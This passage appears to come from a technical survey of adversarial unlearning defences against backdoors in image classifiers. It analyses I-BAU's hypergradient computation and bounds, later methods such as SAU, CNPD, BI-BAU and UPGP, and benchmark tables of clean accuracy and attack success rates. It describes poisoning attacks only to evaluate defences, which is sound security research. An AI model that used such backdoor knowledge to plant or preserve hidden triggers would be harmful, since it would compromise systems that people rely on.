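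*On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues, 2020) analyses problems where hypergradients matter more than in I-BAU. A typical one is choosing a network's training settings, where the inner search minimises the loss on training data and the outer search minimises the loss on separate validation data. Even after a perfect inner search, the validation loss still has a slope with respect to the network's weights, so the indirect term doesn't vanish. In I-BAU, by contrast, both searches use the same H.

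The limit on perturbation size can also change the correct gradient. Suppose the defender allows perturbations only up to 0.5. The search again ends at d = 0.5, but this time it has finished, because 0.5 is the worst perturbation allowed. It remains the worst when θ changes slightly, so the true gradient is the direct one, −0.5. Adding the indirect term would wrongly give 0. The implicit formula fails at the edge of the allowed region because the slope there isn't zero. A larger limit makes this less likely, but a network's loss may keep rising up to the edge.

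### Avoiding the large matrices

For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 pixel values and a ResNet-18 with about 11.7 million weights, the response Jacobian would contain 36 billion numbers and take up 144 gigabytes at four bytes per number. I-BAU needs only the product of this matrix with ∇_δ H. That product has one number per weight, like an ordinary gradient.

It obtains the product by first finding the Newton step v, without inverting the Hessian. Starting from v = 0, the fixed-point method repeats the update

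v ← v + α · (∇_δ H + ∇²_δδ H · v)

where α is the step size. Once v stops changing, the expression in brackets must be zero, so v equals −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ · ∇_δ H. The indirect term is then ∇²_θδ H · v.

The method doesn't have to form the Hessian either. It takes the dot product of ∇_δ H and v, which is a single number, and differentiates it with v held constant. The derivative with respect to δ is ∇²_δδ H · v, and the derivative with respect to θ is ∇²_θδ H · v. Standard software computes both by backpropagation.

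In the worked example with α = 0.5, the first five values of v are 0.25, 0.375, 0.438, 0.469 and 0.484. After five updates, the hypergradient is −0.016, close to the true value of 0.

Five more steps of the original search, followed by the direct gradient, would also give −0.016. The results match because each solver update is a step uphill on a quadratic approximation of H, which is exact here. In a real network the results differ, but a longer search is still an obvious alternative to the indirect term. The 20-run test doesn't show which works better for the same computing time.

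Zeng and colleagues mention the conjugate gradient method as another solver. Grazzi and colleagues proved that it converges faster than the fixed-point method when the curvature is well behaved, and it gave the best estimates on average on their four test problems. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) suggests starting the solver from the previous round's v instead of 0, which may save some updates.

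### The algorithm and its cost

I-BAU takes the backdoored network and the clean set as inputs. The defender chooses the size limit C, the number of rounds K, the number of search steps T, and two step sizes, α for the search and β for the weights. Each round works as follows:

1. Set δ to 0.
2. Take T steps of size α that raise H(δ, θ), subject to the size limit.
3. Compute the direct gradient ∇_θ H and the remaining slope ∇_δ H for the resulting perturbation.
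4. Run the solver for a few updates to find v, and use v to compute the indirect term.
5. Add the direct and indirect terms to get the hypergradient.
6. Change the weights to θ − β · (hypergradient).

After the last round, the algorithm returns the repaired network. It discards each perturbation after use and never identifies which one was the attacker's trigger.

Zeng and colleagues used five solver updates per round, and one round was enough for most attacks with a single target class. All-to-all attacks took longer. A CIFAR-10 network with seven triggers, each for a different target class, needed more than 200 rounds, probably because each round works against only one perturbation and can leave the other triggers almost untouched. The two TrojanNN triggers were easier to find than the rest, perhaps because the attacker had optimised them to activate the network strongly.

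Users choose the number of rounds. The example in *I-BAU*, the code published by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, runs three rounds with five solver updates each. BackdoorBench's separate implementation, *defense.i_bau*, defaults to ten rounds with ten updates each. In both programs the option K sets the number of solver updates, whereas in the paper K is the number of rounds.

The implicit formula depends only on the final perturbation, so I-BAU doesn't have to store the steps of the search that found it. Zeng and colleagues say the extra memory is at most twice what an ordinary gradient needs. The main alternative, differentiating through every step of the search, requires keeping all the steps in memory. When Grazzi and colleagues did this for a text classifier, their 11-gigabyte graphics card ran out of memory somewhere between 50 and 100 steps.

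Differentiating through a short search can also be less accurate. In the worked example, one search step of size 0.5 gives d = θ/2, whose derivative with respect to θ is 0.5. This makes the indirect term 0.25 and the total gradient −0.25. The implicit formula gives the correct total, 0.

Zeng and colleagues estimate I-BAU's running time as the number of rounds, times the number of solver updates per round, times the time for one training pass over the clean set. A single round with five updates would take about as long as five passes. The estimate leaves out the T search steps, so the actual running time is somewhat longer. By the same count, Neural Attention Distillation, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the network as a teacher, takes 60 passes. I-BAU's running time doesn't grow with the number of classes, unlike that of Neural Cleanse. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, I-BAU typically brought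 ASR below 20% in about seven seconds.

### How accurate is the hypergradient?

The convergence theorem for I-BAU limits the error in a single hypergradient. After t steps of both the search and the solver,

‖estimated − true gradient‖ ≤ (c₁ + c₂ · (1 − q^t)/(1 − q)) · ρ(t) + c₃ · q^t

The ρ(t) term comes from stopping the search before it reaches the worst perturbation. ρ(t) bounds the remaining distance, as a fraction of that perturbation's size. The q^t term comes from stopping the solver before it converges. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on how smoothly the loss changes and how large a perturbation the defender allows. Since q is below 1 and ρ(t) falls towards 0, the error vanishes as t grows. Grazzi and colleagues proved the general version, in which the search and the solver can take different numbers of steps.

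The value of q depends on κ, the ratio of the sharpest curvature of the loss to the gentlest:

q = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

Five solver updates reduce the last part of the bound to 37% of c₃ if κ is 10, but only to 90% if κ is 100. So the five updates used in the experiments are enough for an accurate estimate only if the loss curves about equally in all directions.

An accurate gradient in each round doesn't guarantee that the rounds together lead to a robust network. The theorem also doesn't show that the hypergradient is better than the direct gradient. Under the same assumptions, the error of the direct gradient alone is at most η · C · ρ(t), where η measures how fast the direct gradient changes with the perturbation. This bound is never larger than the theorem's bound, because c₁ includes η · C.

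The Newton argument shows a clearer advantage for the hypergradient. Near a smooth peak, halving the remaining distance to the peak roughly halves the direct gradient's error, but it cuts the hypergradient's error to a quarter if the solver is accurate.

The theorem also assumes that H has a single peak and curves downwards from it in every direction. Zeng and colleagues actually write that H is "strongly convex", which means curving upwards. This must be a slip, since the search could not settle on a peak of such a function. Neural networks break the corrected assumption as well:

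- **Several peaks.** A network with seven backdoors can have a separate harmful perturbation for each one, and even a single backdoor usually responds to many patterns.
- **Kinks.** Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group, makes the slope jump when a different value becomes the largest. The network in most of the tests uses it, although its activation function is fairly smooth.
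- **Upward curvature.** Many other networks use ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines. Between kinks, their class scores are linear in δ, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. The loss can therefore curve upwards or stay straight, but it can't curve downwards.

With upward curvature, an exact solution for v would point towards a minimum instead of a peak. A few fixed-point updates starting from 0 still lead uphill, so stopping the solver early may help.

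Grazzi and colleagues tested a case where the assumptions fail by training a classifier whose output is the fixed point of a repeated calculation, without the constraint that makes the calculation converge. The implicit methods were unstable at all but a few learning rates. Differentiating through every step was more reliable but used more memory. I-BAU's success on real networks is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't explain.

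### Does the repair extend to new pictures?

A clean set contains at most a few thousand pictures, so a network could learn to resist perturbations on those and still respond to them on other pictures. Adversarial training has this problem. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) mentions a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified about 96% of perturbed training pictures but only 47% of perturbed test pictures.

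Zeng and colleagues derive two bounds on the probability that the repaired network misclassifies a new picture with a perturbation δ. Both hold with probability at least 1 − ξ over the choice of the clean set. For a linear classifier, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixel values, the bound is

P(error) ≤ R + 2A(B + C)/√n + 3 · √(ln(1/ξ)/(2n))

R is the error on the perturbed clean set. It counts mistakes in full and correct answers in part if the true label's score leads by less than a chosen margin γ. A limits the size of the weights, and B limits the ℓ2 norm of a picture. Four times as many clean pictures would halve everything after R.

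For linear classifiers with a separate perturbation for each picture, Yin and colleagues found an unavoidable extra term proportional to √d, where d is the number of pixel values (√d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture). Sharing one perturbation across pictures might seem to explain why I-BAU's bound has no √d factor.

The difference comes from how the two papers measure a perturbation. Yin and colleagues use an ℓ∞ limit, which lets every pixel value change by up to ε. Changing all d values by ε produces an ℓ2 norm of ε√d. Zeng and colleagues limit the ℓ2 norm directly to C, so the dimension doesn't appear explicitly in their bound, but it does if C is set to ε√d.

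Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, settle the matter with a general formula for per-input attacks. The dimension factor is

max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1)

where r identifies the norm for perturbations and p the norm for weights. With r = ∞ and p = 2 the factor is √d, as in the earlier result. With r = p = 2, as in I-BAU, it is 1, even though each picture has its own perturbation.

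I-BAU's linear bound also seems to lack a factor of 1/γ that appears in the corresponding bound by Yin and colleagues. Without this factor, a defender could lower R by choosing a tiny margin, and the other terms would not increase.

The bound for neural networks is longer:

P(error) ≤ R + 8/n + 48 · ln(n) · (‖X‖ + √n) · √ln(2W(W + n)) / (γn) · S + 3 · √(ln(1/ξ)/(2n))

X is the table of all the clean pictures, and W is the width of the network's widest layer. S combines the sizes of the weights in all the layers with the steepness of the activation functions. The proof treats the shared perturbation's effect on the first layer as additional weights, so that an existing bound for ordinary training can cover it.

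The bound as printed doesn't support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that more clean pictures improve the guarantee. The proof adds a copy of the perturbation's effect for every picture, which introduces a factor of √n into S. ‖X‖ also grows like √n, so the two factors cancel the n in the denominator and leave a term that grows slowly, like ln(n). The proof looks repairable, because the copies are identical and one would be enough.

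The limit is also far too large to be useful. With 5,000 clean pictures, a width of 512 and a margin of 1, the factor multiplying S exceeds 22 even without ‖X‖. A limit on a probability guarantees nothing unless it is below 1, so S would have to be tiny for this limit to mean anything.

Experiments are more encouraging. Zeng and colleagues repaired a ResNet-18 using clean sets of different sizes, then compared its error rates on training and test data containing the original trigger. The gap shrank from 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean pictures to 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000.

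They also report that the gap was smaller in wider networks, 0.35 points at a width of 512 and 0.24 at 1,024, and say that this agrees with the theorem. But the theorem's bound rises slightly with width, by about 2.5% over that range if everything else stays the same. The networks also had entirely different designs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of width.

Even with a much tighter bound, R would have to be the error under the attacker's trigger, or under the worst perturbation within the limit, but the defender can measure the error only for perturbations that the search has found. If the search misses a stronger perturbation, the measured error can be close to zero while the backdoor still works.

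## What did later adversarial unlearning methods change?

I-BAU trains a network against whichever perturbation does the most harm, even if it is unrelated to the attacker's trigger. Later methods still alternate between searching for perturbations and adjusting the weights, but they look for perturbations more closely related to the backdoor. Some also restrict how the weights may change, so that removing the backdoor does less damage to ordinary classification.

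### Why an arbitrary perturbation is a poor substitute

Wei and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial training on a backdoored Tiny ImageNet network. At one point, the share of images that a perturbation could make the network misclassify was 96 percentage points higher than the attack success rate (ASR), the share on which the trigger still worked. The backdoor was almost gone, but training was still targeting errors that the attacker had not planted. Clean accuracy dropped significantly, and ASR fluctuated during training.

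A perturbation can also lead to the wrong class. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, repaired a CIFAR-10 network with a TrojanNN backdoor several times, changing only the label that the perturbations aimed for:

- With the attacker's target class, the backdoor disappeared steadily and accuracy hardly suffered.
- With a class other than the attacker's, the repair failed.
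- With random classes, or with any wrong label allowed, ASR swung up and down during training.

I-BAU also accepts any wrong label, but unlike this test, it doesn't compute a separate perturbation for each image, so the result applies to it only indirectly.

### Errors that two networks share

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), the method of Wei and colleagues, keeps an unchanged copy of the backdoored network, f_b, alongside the network under repair, f_θ. Suppose a perturbed stop sign fools f_θ. There are three possibilities:

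| Label from f_b | Label from f_θ | Could this be the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Speed limit | Yes |
| Stop | Yield | No |
| Speed limit | Yield | No |

Wei and colleagues call the picture in the top row a shared adversarial example because both networks give it the same wrong label. If a trigger made f_b predict "speed limit" and still works on f_θ, then f_θ must also predict "speed limit", so the other two rows can't show a backdoor that still works.

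This reasoning leads to a bound on the backdoor:

R_trigger ≤ R_shared ≤ R_any

R_trigger, R_any and R_shared are all shares of the clean pictures from outside the target class. R_trigger is the share that the trigger sends to the target class, which is the ASR on the clean set. R_any is the share that some allowed perturbation makes f_θ misclassify. R_shared counts the same pictures as R_any, except that a picture on which the trigger worked in f_b counts only if it has a shared adversarial example.

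In a hypothetical set of 100 such pictures, the trigger worked on 95 before the repair and still works on 10 halfway through. Of the original 95, 30 now have a shared adversarial example. The 5 on which the trigger failed before the repair all have an adversarial example of some kind, which brings the total to 35. If 90 of the 100 pictures have any adversarial example, the bound is 10% ≤ 35% ≤ 90%. Lowering the 35% to zero would remove the backdoor without making the network robust to every adversarial example.

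The bound holds only if the attacker's change to each picture is within the allowed perturbations. It also offers no advantage at the start, when f_θ and f_b are identical and share every adversarial example. A shared error therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor caused it. Focusing on shared errors mainly helps to exclude new errors that appear as the two networks diverge.

A defender can't calculate R_shared, because that requires knowing the target class and which pictures the trigger worked on. SAU counts shared examples across the whole clean set instead. Wei and colleagues prove that ignoring which pictures the trigger worked on loses at most 1 minus the original ASR, which is 5 points in the example. They argue that including the target class matters little if it makes up a small part of the clean set.

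### SAU's two objectives

For each clean picture x with label y, SAU searches for a perturbation δ that maximises

0.01 · ½ · [L(f_θ(x + δ), y) + L(f_b(x + δ), y)] − JS(f_θ(x + δ), f_b(x + δ))

The first part rewards perturbations that fool both networks. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two networks give the same probabilities, so subtracting it favours perturbations that lead both networks to make the same mistake.

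The repair then minimises the average of

L(f_θ(x), y) − log(1 − p_θ(ỹ | x + δ))

where ỹ is the label that f_b gives the perturbed picture, and p_θ is the probability that f_θ assigns to that label. The second term applies only when ỹ is wrong. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Take a small batch of clean pictures and give each one a starting perturbation.
2. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the search objective, then cut back any change larger than 0.2.
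3. Repeat the second step until there have been five moves.
4. Update the weights of f_θ once to lower the repair loss, leaving f_b unchanged.

SAU gives each picture its own perturbation, so it doesn't assume that one added pattern works on every picture. It also has no hypergradient and treats the perturbations as fixed when it updates the weights. Zeng and colleagues found this simple alternation unstable with universal perturbations.

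The repair loss does not reward classifying a perturbed picture correctly. If f_b labels a perturbed stop sign "speed limit" and f_θ gives that label a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3. If f_θ instead labels the sign "yield" and gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.01, although the answer is still wrong. This probably explains why the road-sign network that SAU repaired still misclassified almost nine in ten triggered signs.

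Wei and colleagues tested the search and the repair separately by replacing each with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. The figures are clean accuracy / ASR in per cent on Tiny ImageNet, averaged over five runs.

| Search | Repair | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | SAU's penalty | 50.60 / 0.27 | 51.47 / 1.02 |
| Shared errors | True labels | 37.21 / 0.30 | 38.35 / 1.77 |
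| Any error | SAU's penalty | 53.05 / 28.57 | 53.16 / 69.22 |
| Any error | True labels | 46.66 / 2.48 | 46.39 / 38.03 |

In SAU, the search for shared errors removes the backdoor, while the penalty protects clean accuracy by allowing the network to give some other wrong answer for a perturbed picture. This lowers recovered accuracy, but clean accuracy fell by another 13 points when the network had to learn the true label of every perturbed picture.

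SAU removed WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet, where it left an ASR of 85.75%. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to SAU's limit of 0.2 on changes to pixel values, since WaNet's largest change averages 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.172 on CIFAR-10. However, SAU removed the BadNets backdoor on both datasets, even though the BadNets trigger, a white square, changes dark pixels by far more than 0.2. The bound no longer holds when a trigger exceeds the limit, but SAU can still remove the backdoor, so WaNet probably survived for another reason.

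### Using the backdoored network's answer as a clue

Zhu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SAU, address the defender's ignorance of the target class. Their first method, NPD, inserts one small layer into the backdoored network and trains only that layer. The layer applies a linear transformation to the network's features that is meant to filter out the trigger's features. For each clean picture, NPD treats the most likely wrong class as the target and computes a perturbation towards it. Unlike SAU's loss, NPD's loss rewards predicting the true label on perturbed pictures.

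A wrong guess about the target class can make the repair fail, so the second method, CNPD, trains the filter against every class in turn. When a new picture arrives, the original backdoored network classifies it first, and that label determines how the filter works. If the picture has a working trigger, the label is the target class, which was unknown during the repair.

The simplest version has a separate filter for each class, which requires a lot of resources when there are many classes. Two others use a single filter that takes the class label as input. All of them need two passes through the network for every picture, and the backdoored weights stay in place, so anyone who removes the filter restores the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound like SAU's, but it assumes that the trigger stays within the perturbation limit and originally worked on every picture.

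### When clean and backdoor features overlap

Even a perturbation that matches the trigger can be hard to unlearn without harming accuracy. If the target class is "bird", for example, unlearning a Narcissus trigger may also weaken features the network needs to recognise birds.

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studied this overlap across 14 attacks and 12 defences. It treats ordinary classification and the backdoor as two tasks. A network trained on poisoned data learns the backdoor within a few passes, then gradually learns to classify clean pictures. If the weight changes for the two tasks are orthogonal (at right angles), learning one barely affects the other. This helps explain why retraining on clean pictures often leaves a backdoor intact.

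Defences were especially weak against attacks with low orthogonality, where the two tasks overlap. They also worked poorly when the relation between triggered inputs and the target output was far from linear.

Zhang and colleagues use "orthogonal" loosely. They accept an angle of about 70°, and they measured 78.79° for a BadNets backdoor after ordinary training. At 70°, a step in one direction still moves about a third as far in the other. By comparison, two random directions among the 11.7 million weights of a ResNet-18 would typically be within a few hundredths of a degree of 90°. The tasks are therefore far from independent, although they are separate enough for a network to learn both.

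### What counts as complete unlearning?

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from CNPD's, adds a third task. Its method, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), treats the network as learning the clean task, then the backdoor, and then the unlearning task. Catastrophic forgetting is a network's tendency to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Developers usually try to prevent it, but BI-BAU tries to cause it for the backdoor alone.

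Let θ_c, θ_b and θ_u be the weights after the three tasks, and f_c, f_b and f_u the corresponding networks. Unlearning is complete if

f_u(x) = f_c(x)

for every clean picture and every poisoned one. The repaired network must behave like a never-poisoned twin, a network trained in the same way without the poison. This is stricter than a low ASR, because it also requires the twin's answers on triggered pictures, and these are mostly correct.

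To derive a condition for this, Zhu and colleagues approximate the network as linear in its weights. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which they assume stays the same throughout. Then

f_u(x) − f_c(x) = g(x) · [(θ_u − θ_b) + (θ_b − θ_c)]

The first bracketed difference is the change from unlearning, and the second is the change from the backdoor. If the backdoor is orthogonal to the clean task, it has no effect on clean pictures, so unlearning must not affect them either. On poisoned pictures, the two changes must cancel. Unlearning should therefore move directly opposite to the backdoor direction and stay orthogonal to the clean direction.

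Reversing the backdoor's change to the weights is enough to remove the backdoor, but the proof doesn't show that it is necessary. Suppose a network has three weights, and the gradient of the target class's score is (1, 0, 0) on clean pictures and (0, 1, 1) on poisoned ones. The backdoor changed the weights by (0, 1, 1), which raised the score on poisoned pictures by 2. Subtracting (0, 1, 1) cancels this increase. Subtracting (0, 2, 0) also cancels it and doesn't change the score on clean pictures, even though it doesn't restore the original weights.

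The two repairs differ on other patterns. The backdoor also added 2 points to a pattern with the gradient (0, 0, 2). The exact reversal removes those points, but the other repair does not. Both repairs meet the definition of complete unlearning, because it covers only clean pictures and the attacker's own poisoned ones. A network can therefore meet the definition and still have a residual backdoor that testing with the original trigger would no longer detect.

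### Building perturbations without the clean network

The condition also suggests that a useful perturbed picture, like a real triggered one, should get the target class from the backdoored network and its true label from the clean network. However, the defender has only the backdoored network.

BI-BAU handles this with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for estimating two interdependent unknowns by holding each fixed in turn while estimating the other. Here the unknowns are the perturbed pictures and the weights of the clean network, and the network under repair serves as a running estimate of the clean one.

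In the expectation step, BI-BAU holds the weights fixed and adjusts each perturbation to maximise a combination of three terms:

- **Backdoor.** This term rewards pictures that the backdoored network assigns to the target class, or to any wrong class if the target is unknown.
- **Content.** This one penalises pictures that the current network misclassifies. It also penalises a difference between the current network's answer and the backdoored network's answer to the unperturbed picture.
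- **Direction.** A perturbation scores higher if it shifts the picture's features along the difference between the backdoored network's final-layer weights and the current ones. A setting called k controls the preferred angle between this shift and the original features.

In the maximisation step, it holds the pictures fixed and trains the network on clean and perturbed pictures with their true labels. Two more terms control which weights change:

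(θ_b − θ)ᵀ F_c (θ_b − θ) and 1 / [1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀ F_u (θ_b − θ)]

F_c and F_u are Fisher information matrices, which measure how strongly the weights affect the network's predictions on clean and perturbed pictures. The first term penalises changes to weights that matter for clean pictures. The second term shrinks as weights that matter for perturbed pictures move away from their backdoored values in either direction, so only the training on true labels determines whether these changes weaken the backdoor.

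BI-BAU searches for images that only the backdoored network misclassifies, unlike SAU, which looks for images on which the backdoored network and the network being repaired make the same mistake. The two networks are identical at the start, so BI-BAU's backdoor and content terms work against each other. The weight difference in its direction term is also zero at that point and can't guide the search. Later, that difference is the change the repair has made to the final layer, which approximates the backdoor direction only if the repair is already removing the backdoor.

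In theory, the expectation step estimates a whole distribution of perturbed pictures, but the procedure takes 20 gradient steps and returns one perturbed version of each picture. It has no entropy term like MESA's to keep the results varied.

### Does BI-BAU's argument hold?

The linear approximation is most accurate for very wide networks, whose gradients hardly change during training. Ordinary networks learn new features, including the trigger detectors that Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign networks. An argument that holds the gradient g(x) constant leaves out how such detectors form.

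The theory also simplifies the order of the tasks by putting the clean task first, although a network trained on poisoned data learns the backdoor early. Zhu and colleagues tested both orders on CIFAR-10 and got similar clean accuracy and ASR. However, they tested only BadNets, one of the easier backdoors to separate from the clean task, and mixed a few examples from the other task into each stage.

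The separation fails for some attacks, as their choice of settings shows. The direction term favours an angle of 180° − k · 90° between the feature shift and the original features. For most attacks they set k to 0.8, which gives 108°, fairly close to the right angle in the theory. For SIG, Narcissus and two attacks designed to hide poisoned features among clean ones, they set k to 0.2, which gives 162°, so the perturbation works almost directly against the picture's own features. For these attacks they also raised the learning rate fivefold and divided the weight of the term that protects clean pictures by 100. A defender who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know which settings to use.

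Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack that makes the features of poisoned pictures more similar to those of the target class. BI-BAU still reduced the average ASR to 5.95%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points. They acknowledge that an attack that makes these features overlap even more might defeat the method.

Their experiments support the general idea of combining removal with protection. Across four attacks, ordinary adversarial training gave 85.12% clean accuracy and 5.32% ASR. Adding only the terms aimed at the backdoor lowered these to 80.82% and 3.00%. Adding the protective terms too gave 84.16% and 1.60%. The terms aimed at the backdoor made a much larger difference when the researchers tried to re-activate it. This test didn't include SIG or Narcissus, so it doesn't show how much each term helps when the overlap is greatest.

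### Keeping the update away from clean data

A more direct way to protect clean accuracy is to change the weight update itself. *UPGP*, by Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), first looks for the backdoor examples, so the defender evidently needs data that contain some. It measures how the weights would change if the network forgot a group of examples. Changes computed from normal examples affect backdoor examples less, which helps to identify the backdoor examples.

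The reason lies in the inner product of the two groups' gradients, which Li and colleagues call unlearning sensitivity. If g is the gradient of the loss on normal data and u is the proposed unlearning direction, a small step of size η changes that loss by about η · (g · u). UPGP removes the part of u that causes this change. With a single gradient g, the projected direction is

u′ = u − (g · u / ‖g‖²) · g

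For g = (1, 0) and u = (2, 1), this gives u′ = (0, 1). The inner product of g and u′ is zero, so a small enough step barely affects the loss on normal data. Larger steps can still increase that loss because the gradients change along the way.

Updates without such a restriction can easily damage more than the backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested gradient ascent on the image–text model CLIP, raising the loss on triggered examples. One or two passes could remove the backdoor, but further training often sharply reduced clean accuracy.

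Projection works best when the two tasks are nearly separate. If u and g are 70° apart, u′ is 94% as long as u. At 20°, it is only 34% as long, and the discarded part may have been needed to remove the backdoor. Li and colleagues report an average drop in ASR of over 96 points across six attack scenarios, with no loss on the main task. This suggests that the tasks had little harmful overlap in those scenarios, but an attack designed to create such overlap might produce a different result.

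Other methods look for a direction in the network's activations instead of its weights. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) penalises movements of the activations towards the trigger, which can be a natural object or feature. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalcin, Krcek and colleagues, 2026) identifies a trigger direction when the trigger is already known.

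However, removing such a direction can fail even when the trigger is known. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) used matching clean and triggered features from a CIFAR-10 network, which a real defender wouldn't have, to project out the trigger's contribution. This worked mainly for BadNets. ASR remained at 68.3% for WaNet, 88.8% for Blended and 94.1% for SIG.

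## How do the repair methods compare on accuracy and attack success?

The ranking of the repair methods depends heavily on the attack. When Zeng and colleagues introduced I-BAU in 2021, it was the only method in their comparison that worked against every attack. In a 2026 retest with a larger network and newer attacks, it failed in three of eight cases. A repair can also lower a network's accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove, which makes accuracy figures harder to interpret.

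### I-BAU's original tests

Zeng and colleagues used a small version of VGG, an older image classifier design, with six convolutional layers. They poisoned 20% of the training pictures in most tests, a high ratio. For CIFAR-10, they gave each defence 5,000 clean pictures from the test set and used the other 5,000 to measure the result.

I-BAU was compared with trigger synthesis methods, including Neural Cleanse, and with two widely used methods that don't look for a trigger, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). Fine-pruning switches off neurons that clean pictures hardly activate, then retrains the rest of the network on clean pictures. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean pictures, then trains the original to respond to the same parts of each picture as the copy.

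The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results as clean accuracy / attack success rate (ASR), both in per cent. "Smooth" is a trigger without sharp edges, designed to be hard to notice.

| Attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | NAD | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.94 / 98.28 | 83.42 / 8.76 | 82.22 / 96.66 | 78.72 / 11.66 | 83.35 / 12.30 |
| Blended | 84.82 / 99.78 | 83.08 / 33.96 | 81.24 / 89.78 | 77.48 / 13.02 | 82.30 / 12.96 |
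| Smooth | 85.34 / 99.24 | 83.72 / 46.88 | 82.66 / 9.44 | 77.22 / 54.38 | 83.46 / 18.30 |
| All-to-all | 86.38 / 85.02 | 85.38 / 82.88 | 84.48 / 66.46 | 75.70 / 2.34 | 80.34 / 10.46 |
| Seven triggers, seven targets | 85.96 / 98.37 | no trigger found | 83.42 / 73.18 | 77.38 / 10.93 | 77.44 / 12.96 |

I-BAU performed consistently, keeping ASR below 20% in every test and never losing more than 10 points of accuracy. Neural Cleanse did slightly better against BadNets, and fine-pruning did much better against the Smooth trigger, but each failed badly in other tests. I-BAU also worked when the attacker altered only 0.5% of the training data with a TrojanNN trigger, lowering ASR from 98.58% to 13.08%, about as well as Neural Cleanse.

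Zeng and colleagues treat 10% as the chance level for ASR because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but that level applies to a network that guesses at random. A network with 83% clean accuracy misclassifies 17% of pictures, or about 2% for each of the nine wrong classes if the errors are spread evenly. An ASR of 12.30% therefore suggests that the backdoor still worked on some pictures, unless the count includes pictures that already belong to the target class.

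I-BAU's accuracy figures on CIFAR-10 also depend partly on how the test was designed. Clean accuracy tended to fall as the repair went on, so Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU's results at the point where accuracy had dropped to about that of the most effective baseline. A real defender couldn't choose that point, because finding the most effective baseline requires the attacker's trigger.

The results on German road signs don't have this problem, since Zeng and colleagues ran I-BAU for a fixed 100 rounds. Across eight attacks, ASR fell to between 0.04% and 5.11%, and clean accuracy rose each time, probably because the clean set gave the network new examples to learn from. With seven triggers at once, average ASR fell from 99.37% to 4.18%. NAD did poorly on this dataset, with clean accuracy below 48% in every test. Its standard procedure flips training images at random, which helps with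 animals and vehicles but can turn one road sign into another.

In separate tests on CIFAR-10, I-BAU lowered the attack success rate from 99.62% to 10.80% for WaNet and from 99.20% to 9.58% for Input-Aware. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points for WaNet and 0.8 points for Input-Aware.

### Was I-BAU 13 times faster?

According to the abstract of the I-BAU paper, the method was more than 13 times as fast as the most efficient baseline when the attack had one trigger and one target class. The paper's own timings, which give the average number of seconds each method needed to bring ASR below 20%, don't support this.

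| Method | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.82 | 7.84 |
| Fine-pruning | 45.33 | 83.78 |
| NAD | 79.90 | 79.14 |
| Neural Cleanse | 384.92 | 1,864.96 |

I-BAU was 6.6 times as fast as fine-pruning, the fastest baseline on CIFAR-10, and 10.1 times as fast as NAD, the fastest on road signs. The largest ratio between I-BAU and either of these baselines is only 11.7. The fine-pruning figure is also hard to interpret, since on CIFAR-10 fine-pruning brought the attack success rate below 20% for only one of the seven single-target triggers.

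I-BAU was still clearly the fastest method in the comparison. It was 56 times as fast as Neural Cleanse, which searches every class separately, on CIFAR-10 and 238 times as fast on the 43 classes of road signs.

### The 2026 retest

Zhu and colleagues, who developed BI-BAU, compared it with older repair methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each defence used 5% of the training data (2,500 pictures) as its clean set. The comparison included Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which Zeng and colleagues had not tested. ANP removes the neurons that cause the most errors when their weights change slightly.

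Besides the clean-label attacks SIG and Narcissus, the attacks included two that the earlier tests lacked, Refool and ISSBA. Refool overlays a picture with what looks like a reflection in glass, and ISSBA hides a different faint trigger in each picture. Before the repairs, every attack had an ASR above 99%. The table gives the ASR after the repairs, in per cent. The BI-BAU results are for the version that isn't given the target class.

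| Attack | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF | ANP | I-BAU | SAU | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.40 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 1.10 |
| Blended | 0.00 | 5.60 | 4.30 | 46.40 | 8.00 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 11.36 | 8.88 | 0.40 | 2.80 | 1.82 | 1.20 |
| Refool | 18.30 | 20.60 | 0.70 | 12.30 | 3.10 | 4.10 |
| Input-Aware | 2.70 | 3.80 | 4.20 | 4.30 | 6.80 | 0.60 |
| ISSBA | 10.30 | 9.50 | 3.20 | 9.60 | 12.10 | 1.40 |
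| SIG | 99.57 | 83.26 | 11.95 | 93.62 | 35.22 | 0.51 |
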